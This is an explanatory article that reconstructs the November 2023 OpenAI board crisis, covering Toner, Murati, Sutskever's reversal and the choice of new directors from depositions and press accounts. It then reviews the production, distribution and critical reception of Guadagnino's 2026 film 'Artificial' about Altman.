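Accounts of Toner's answer to the executives vary. The Times reported that Jason Kwon told the directors on Friday that their duty could not be to let the company die, and Toner replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The Journal reported a similar reply but dated it only to "over the weekend". Sutskever recalled at his deposition that the executives had warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that Toner had answered even more directly than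 the lawyer's paraphrase suggested. Her point was defensible, since the directors' duty was to the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No'".

Sutskever had misjudged how the staff would react. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, read to him from Hagey's March 2025 article, and he confirmed the sentence about waiting for favourable board dynamics. Another sentence described him as "astounded" by the reaction because he "had expected the employees of OpenAI to cheer". He replied, "I had not expected them to cheer," but said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

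Sutskever had not spoken to Hagey for the article and did not know who had. Both sentences describe what he was thinking, so they must have come from other people or from things he had told them. Hagey was right about his patience and that he had misread the employees, but by his account she exaggerated how he had misread them. Two years later, he had some reason to make his expectations sound less naive, and nobody else can say for certain what they were. Passages in any of these accounts that report a person's private thoughts without quoting that person warrant similar caution.

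### The approach to Anthropic

In reply to Eddy's questions, Sutskever also testified that on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told her fellow directors on a call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The first reconstructions in the Journal and the Times do not mention the proposal.

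A call followed with Anthropic's leaders, including the sibling co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that they were excited but raised practical obstacles, which he could not describe. He said the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. He was very unhappy about the idea, but he said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner seemed the most supportive.

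Toner has publicly disputed his recollection. He had first-hand knowledge of the calls he joined, but he did not know how the contact began, and his ranking of the directors' enthusiasm was an impression. OpenAI's lawyer also had a reason to bring the subject up, because a director who favoured handing OpenAI to a rival would look less like a guardian of its mission. By his account, the board was considering a merger the same weekend it was talking to Altman. The Times reported that D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman shortly before eight on Saturday morning to ask for his help in steadying the company. Altman's text to Nadella that morning, saying he was on a board call, supports the timing.

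### Murati's part

In November 2023 Murati looked like one of Altman's allies. On Saturday she joined his supporters at his house and told the board that she could no longer be interim chief executive. On Sunday she told staff in a note that he would be returning to the office. Duhigg described her working with Nadella to reverse the firing and did not mention that she had complained to directors about Altman.

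In March 2024, the Times first publicly connected Murati with the ouster, and she denied the connection. A year later, Hagey wrote in an excerpt, quoted in part by the blogger Manton Reece, that the directors felt unable to reveal that Murati had supplied some of their most detailed evidence. They had counted on her to calm employees while they looked for a chief executive, but "she was leading her colleagues in a revolt against the board." Hagey's account gives a second reason for the directors' silence, besides their lawyer's advice. Mowshowitz points out that protecting Murati could not explain a failure to tell Murati herself why they fired Altman.

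According to Fortune (2025), Hao's book puts much of the blame for the failed ouster on Murati and Sutskever, who moved too slowly and did not win over key executives.

Murati's own messages then came out in the trial. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes 78 texts that she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked whether the signs were good or bad, and she answered, "Directionally very bad." She told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", so they had given her an explanation by then, whatever they had withheld on Friday. She also said they were about to appoint Shear and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". When Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, she said yes.

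Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" during this period, "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and failing to realize "that she was the wind". She said Murati had shown no interest in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the firing. According to Toner, Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that her own support would have legitimized it.

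The directors bear some of the blame for this. They gave Murati less than a day to prepare, treated a promise of silence as support, and gave executives talking points that the Journal's sources said added nothing to the public announcement. Toner also has an interest in explaining why the plan failed. "Passive" is an odd description of Murati, who was texting Altman through the night and lobbying Microsoft. Her messages suggest that she was working on his behalf, or at least to keep the company together. On Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that researchers would not leave for "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk).

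Murati says her complaints were about management. "I was asking Sam to lead, and lead with clarity," she testified, and not to undermine her ability to do her job. A September 2022 document supports her account. It lists her criticisms, including "constant panic" over projects and people and Altman's habit of taking concerns about her area to others, and she apparently shared it with him. Someone could want her boss to manage better and still object to his dismissal. But this does not answer Toner's complaint that Murati let colleagues believe the board had acted without cause when she had supplied much of the cause.

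Farrow and Marantz report that Murati was also under pressure. Altman told her that his supporters were "going all out" to discredit her and others behind the firing, according to someone who knew of the conversation. Altman told the reporters that he did not recall the exchange. Neither the reporters nor Murati has said that it changed what she did.

### The letter, the money and Sutskever's reversal

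Sources differ on how many employees signed the letter to the board because they counted at different times. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 of 700 staff on Monday, the Journal more than 700 of 770 by the end of that day, and The Verge's later article on Murati more than 750 within days. Duhigg says that Murati and her colleagues wrote the letter. Farrow and Marantz write that "even Murati eventually signed", which is misleading, because hers was the first name on it. The signatories complained that the board had replaced her as interim chief executive "against the best interests of the company". She had told the directors on Saturday that she could not continue in the post.

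Altman knew about the letter before the board received it. During the overnight texts he asked Murati whether it was time to send it, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The protest was therefore partly coordinated with Altman, whose return it sought. The signatures may still have been sincere, but Farrow and Marantz report that some hesitant employees received imploring calls and messages from colleagues.

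Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital suggested that the suspended tender offer would go ahead only if Altman returned, according to Farrow and Marantz. Many employees stood to make millions of dollars from selling their shares. Microsoft's promise to match their compensation made the threat to leave much less risky. Financial incentives, loyalty to Altman and anger at an unexplained decision all pushed employees toward supporting him, and none of the accounts has a way to separate their effects. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity, and his lawyer instructed him not to say what it was worth.

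Sutskever changed sides more abruptly than anyone else in the story. On Sunday night Brockman's wife, Anna, pleaded with him in the lobby of OpenAI's offices to reconsider. "Shortly afterward, he did," Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin wrote in the Journal, implying that her appeal moved him. The Times describes him standing "stone-faced", then reports that his name was on the letter the next morning. Early on Monday Murati texted Scott that the board was close to resigning and that "Ilya signed our petition."

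In a deposition quoted by Farrow and Marantz, Sutskever gave a reason unrelated to the lobby, saying he had felt that if Altman did not return, "then OpenAI would be destroyed". That fits his reaction to Toner's remark about the company's destruction, his opposition to a merger with Anthropic, and his public apology, in which he wrote that he "never intended to harm OpenAI" but did not withdraw anything he had said about Altman. He seems to have changed his mind about the consequences of the firing while keeping his opinion of Altman.

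### Choosing the new directors

On Sunday the directors were open to Altman's return if both sides could agree on a new board, according to the Times investigation. His camp suggested candidates including Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, a founder of the software company VMware. Both sides accepted Bret Taylor, but they argued over whether Altman should regain his board seat and whether a law firm should review his conduct.

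The Times credits D'Angelo with breaking the deadlock by proposing Lawrence Summers, whom Altman liked. With Summers on the list, Altman gave up his demand for a board seat and agreed to an investigation. Texts that GeekWire published show that Altman consulted Microsoft closely that Tuesday. When he asked about one candidate, whose name is redacted in the court copy, Nadella answered "No". Scott gave someone a "strong no" and then a "Strong strong no". GeekWire calls this "something closer to a shadow veto".

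The exchange about Summers suggests that Microsoft's influence had limits. Smith objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and that leaving Altman's future in his hands was "too risky". Altman said he would accept the arrangement anyway and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. The texts show only one side of the negotiation, so it is unclear whether the rejected candidates were dropped because of Microsoft or because the directors did not want them either.

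Altman's own role in the settlement is harder to discount. He texted Nadella a proposal under which Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would form the board, Altman would be chief executive, and Taylor would handle the investigation into him. McCauley later testified that when Taylor had been considered for a board seat before, she had worried that he was too deferential to Altman. But a person familiar with the old board's discussions told Duhigg in 2023 that OpenAI had ended up with "new people who can stand up to him" rather than Altman's cronies. When asked in 2025, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers.

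## How does the film "Artificial" tell the story?

*Artificial* is a comedy drama about OpenAI that begins in 2003 and builds to the crisis of November 2023. The Italian director Luca Guadagnino, known for *Call Me by Your Name* and *Challengers*, made it from a script by Simon Rich, a humorist who used to write for *Saturday Night Live*. Andrew Garfield plays Altman, Yura Borisov plays Sutskever and Monica Barbaro plays Murati. The film has screened at festivals but had not opened in cinemas by early December 2026, so critics are the main source for its plot.

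### From Amazon to Neon

News of the project came out in June 2025. Morris (2025), in *Amazon’s MGM is reportedly making a film about Sam Altman*, cited a Hollywood Reporter story that Amazon's film studio, Amazon MGM, was fast-tracking the film and wanted Guadagnino to direct. Amazon had already invested heavily in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Morris expected viewers to look closely for corporate bias. The main shoot ran from the end of July to October, in San Francisco and Turin. Ruimy (2026) put the budget at $40 million.

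*Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision* (Welch, 2026) reports that Amazon signed a $50 billion deal with OpenAI in February 2026 and dropped the film in June. The studio had planned to release it in early 2027.

Amazon did not specify why it withdrew. When an Italian television host asked Guadagnino why people saw the film as dangerous, he said he could not say much while he was "right in the middle of this situation", according to *Luca Guadagnino Discusses AI After Amazon Drops ‘Artificial’*. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* suggested that the portrait of Altman may have "ruffled some feathers" at Amazon, which is in partnership with OpenAI. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, wondered whether Amazon feared Silicon Valley's reaction, although he did not think the film indicted the people building AI.

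Asked whether he or anyone acting for him had spoken to Amazon about the film, Altman answered, "I did not, and I don't know of anyone else who did." He added that he had never discussed it with Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' Imitation* (Stern, 2026) quotes these remarks from a Vanity Fair interview.

The OpenAI deal gave Amazon a plausible motive to turn the film down, but the evidence that it did so for that reason is circumstantial. Amazon could also have decided to protect a business partner without anyone at OpenAI asking. A24, Netflix, Focus Features, Mubi and Warner Bros' label Clockwork also passed before Neon bought the film for an estimated $20 million, according to The People's Movies' *Andrew Garfield as Sam Altman*. That is half the reported budget, so distributors may have had commercial doubts as well as political ones.

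Neon acquired the worldwide rights in late June, Screen Daily reported. According to Dark Horizons' *First Trailer*, the film went through reshoots and became "markedly darker" than the original script. It premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026 and had a gala screening in London on 11 October. On 18 November, *New 'Artificial' trailer* (Heath, 2026) still gave Christmas Day as the US opening. Dark Horizons describes a limited run from that date and a wider release in January. The film opens in British and Irish cinemas on 22 January 2027, according to *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date* (Hibbs, 2026).

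### Twenty years from Sutskever's point of view

*Artificial* covers two decades, although several news reports describe it as a film about the five days of the crisis. Sutskever is the main character for much of the film. Intertitles and his receding hair mark the passing years, according to *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI* (Adams, 2026).

The story opens in Toronto in 2003, when the 17-year-old Sutskever bursts in on Geoffrey Hinton (Mark Rylance), a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize. Together they build a working AI model, which they sell to Google at auction in 2012. Yorke (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, describes a Google executive called John who cannot see how to make money from their research. Sutskever feels unappreciated at Google, and Altman and Elon Musk (Ike Barinholtz) recruit him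 to help found OpenAI. Dario Amodei joins from Google months later.

The middle of the film follows OpenAI's growth and its party culture. Altman puts the company's expansion ahead of its founding ideals, and Sutskever slowly realizes what he has joined. At the climax, Altman faces Sutskever and the board in a showdown, then overcomes their initial advantage.

Fear of the technology drives Sutskever in the film. Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, describes him as torn between loyalty to his colleagues and a growing fear of what he has spent his life developing. His friendship with Altman makes the conflict personal, and Gohil thinks the film works best when it complicates the safety argument with such ties. The A.V. Club's critic says the film presents Altman as having bet everything on "maximizing speed over safety" and Hinton as a sceptic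 whose doubts have some merit.

Critics disagree about the character of the film's Altman. The Hollywood Reporter, as quoted in mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026), described him as a "completely dishonest personality" who flatters people and then betrays them. Yorke found him the most consistent of the film's "talented grifters" because he never pretends to be benevolent. Gohil found him harder to read as the film went on.

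The film therefore leans toward the safety explanation of the firing, which the former directors' testimony supports only indirectly. Their main complaint was dishonesty, which the film apparently treats more as part of Altman's character than as a series of incidents. The published descriptions are not detailed enough to show whether the script includes the DSB approvals, the OpenAI Startup Fund or Jason Kwon's message about GPT-4 Turbo.

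Telling the story through Sutskever also changes who seems important. Hinton and Musk are major characters, although neither had any part in the board's decision. Cheshire mentions the board only as a group, while the written accounts give Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo large individual roles. Yorke describes Murati as sceptical and, with Hinton, a voice of reason. Creepy Catalog's *Andrew Garfield Morphs into OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* calls Murati's character an interim chief executive turned "scapegoat". That word is hard to reconcile with Murati's documented part in the case against Altman, but it may be the website's judgement and not the film's.

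### What the filmmakers drew on

The published credits name Rich as the writer and list no book or article as the basis for the script, though the closing credits may acknowledge one. According to Cheshire, Rich said at the New York premiere that he had worried about AI ever since a childhood friend warned him of its dangers. Cheshire thought the script showed close study of the subject. Garfield told Esquire's British edition that he based his performance on court transcripts and research and had not met Altman. He also said that anyone who takes responsibility for such a harmful technology must have "a certain ability to dissociate", so he came to the part with a firm view of OpenAI's work.

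The dates limit which transcripts Garfield could have used. Sutskever gave his deposition in October 2025, as the main shoot was ending, and the trial took place the following spring. Garfield must have used earlier court papers for most of his performance, though the reshoots may have allowed him to add something. Studios were already casting the film in June 2025, only weeks after Hagey's and Hao's books appeared, so Rich probably wrote much of the script from the press coverage of 2023 and 2024. Neither he nor Guadagnino has confirmed this.

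### Three scenes and the written record

Critics describe the opening scene more fully than any other, but their accounts differ. In Yorke's version, Sutskever walks into Hinton's classroom to ask for a job as an assistant. Hinton dismisses him, and moments later Sutskever returns and uses a board to show what Hinton's research overlooked. Adams puts the scene in Hinton's office, where Sutskever starts rubbing calculations off the chalkboard almost without a greeting, and Hinton is "not terribly impressed". Cheshire sets it in a lab and says that Sutskever greatly impresses the professor. These could be parts of one longer sequence, but until more people can see the film, there is no settled version to compare with Hinton's and Sutskever's own accounts of their first meeting. Critics also differ on the price in the auction that follows, which Yorke gives as $20 million and ScreenAnarchy's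 *New York 2026 Review* (2026) gives as $44 million.

The film departs more clearly from the record in its scenes of company life. Adams describes Altman getting the whole staff to chant "Feel the AGI!" around campfires and at parties, while he turns them into a cult devoted to himself. The slogan is real, but it was Sutskever's. In an article she co-wrote for The Atlantic during the crisis, Karen Hao reported that Sutskever led employees in the chant at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party. If Adams describes the scenes accurately, the film has moved some of the company's near-religious fervour from Sutskever to Altman. This makes Sutskever look more like Altman's victim, and it leaves out what Hao's reporting showed, that Sutskever was both the most afraid of AGI and the most enthusiastic about it.

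The confrontation at the end should be the easiest scene to check, because the firing, which took place on a video call, is well documented. Cheshire calls the scene a "climactic showdown" but does not say whether the characters are in the same room. The A.V. Club describes the film's Sutskever as so "painfully earnest" that he cannot lie, even with the company's future at stake. The character critics describe is neither patient nor secretive. By his own testimony, the real Sutskever bided his time and hid his memo from Altman, though he may well have been sincere about his reasons.

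Altman has disputed a scene in the film's first trailer. *Amazon Buried the ChatGPT Movie Months After Its $50 Billion Deal* (Strange, 2026) describes his character passing through a security gate into a compound and opening his laptop in a room lined with assault weapons. "There's no bunker with firearms on the wall," Altman told Vanity Fair, though he acknowledged a "survivalist mindset" and said his ranch could operate off-grid. No one has published independent evidence about the room.

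### Reviews and Altman's response

Most of the early reviews are favourable. Cheshire called *Artificial* arguably Guadagnino's best work and praised it for making sense to newcomers. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found it both despairing and exhilarating. Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, thought it explained very well who its characters are and what motivates them. He compared it to *The Wolf of Wall Street* rather than *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about Facebook that also featured Garfield, because he thought *The Social Network* had almost revered its subject. The A.V. Club gave *Artificial* a B.

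Even admirers had reservations. Gohil thought the first half took too long to get going. Yorke admired the two lead performances but said the film was barely about AI and dealt with the race to build it in "broad strokes". Critics disagreed most about Barinholtz's Musk. Gohil called him "an absolute delight", while Cheshire found the performance so cartoonish that it almost did not work.

ScreenAnarchy's critic, Olga Artemyeva, was the harshest. She argued that the film simplifies its world and makes even clever people stupid to keep its message clear, and that Musk's scenes belong in a comedy sketch. In her view, the script reduces Sutskever to his focus on the task at hand, and only Garfield's acting makes Altman convincing. This criticism matters to viewers who want to learn why the board acted. The written accounts depend on people with mixed motives, such as Murati, who would be hard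 to fit into a film with clear heroes and villains.

Before the premiere, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2026), made a related objection in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*. He said that turning a great start-up story into a Bond film without James Bond made it less interesting than reality. He had seen only the trailer, but The A.V. Club's critic, who had seen the whole film, also compared Garfield's Altman to a Bond villain.

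Altman was also responding to the trailer when he told Vanity Fair, "I don't think they're going for accuracy." He added that they were trying to make a good film and might succeed. He made one exception, saying, "He did walk like me." The Hollywood Reporter judged the finished film "notably faithful" and at times "dutifully chronological". Both could be right if the film keeps events in order but invents what happens within them, as the chanting scenes suggest.

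Altman also said that he came across the production filming on his street, saw Garfield dressed as him, and that they waved to each other. Garfield denies that he was there (Italiano, 2026, *'I Wasn't There'*).
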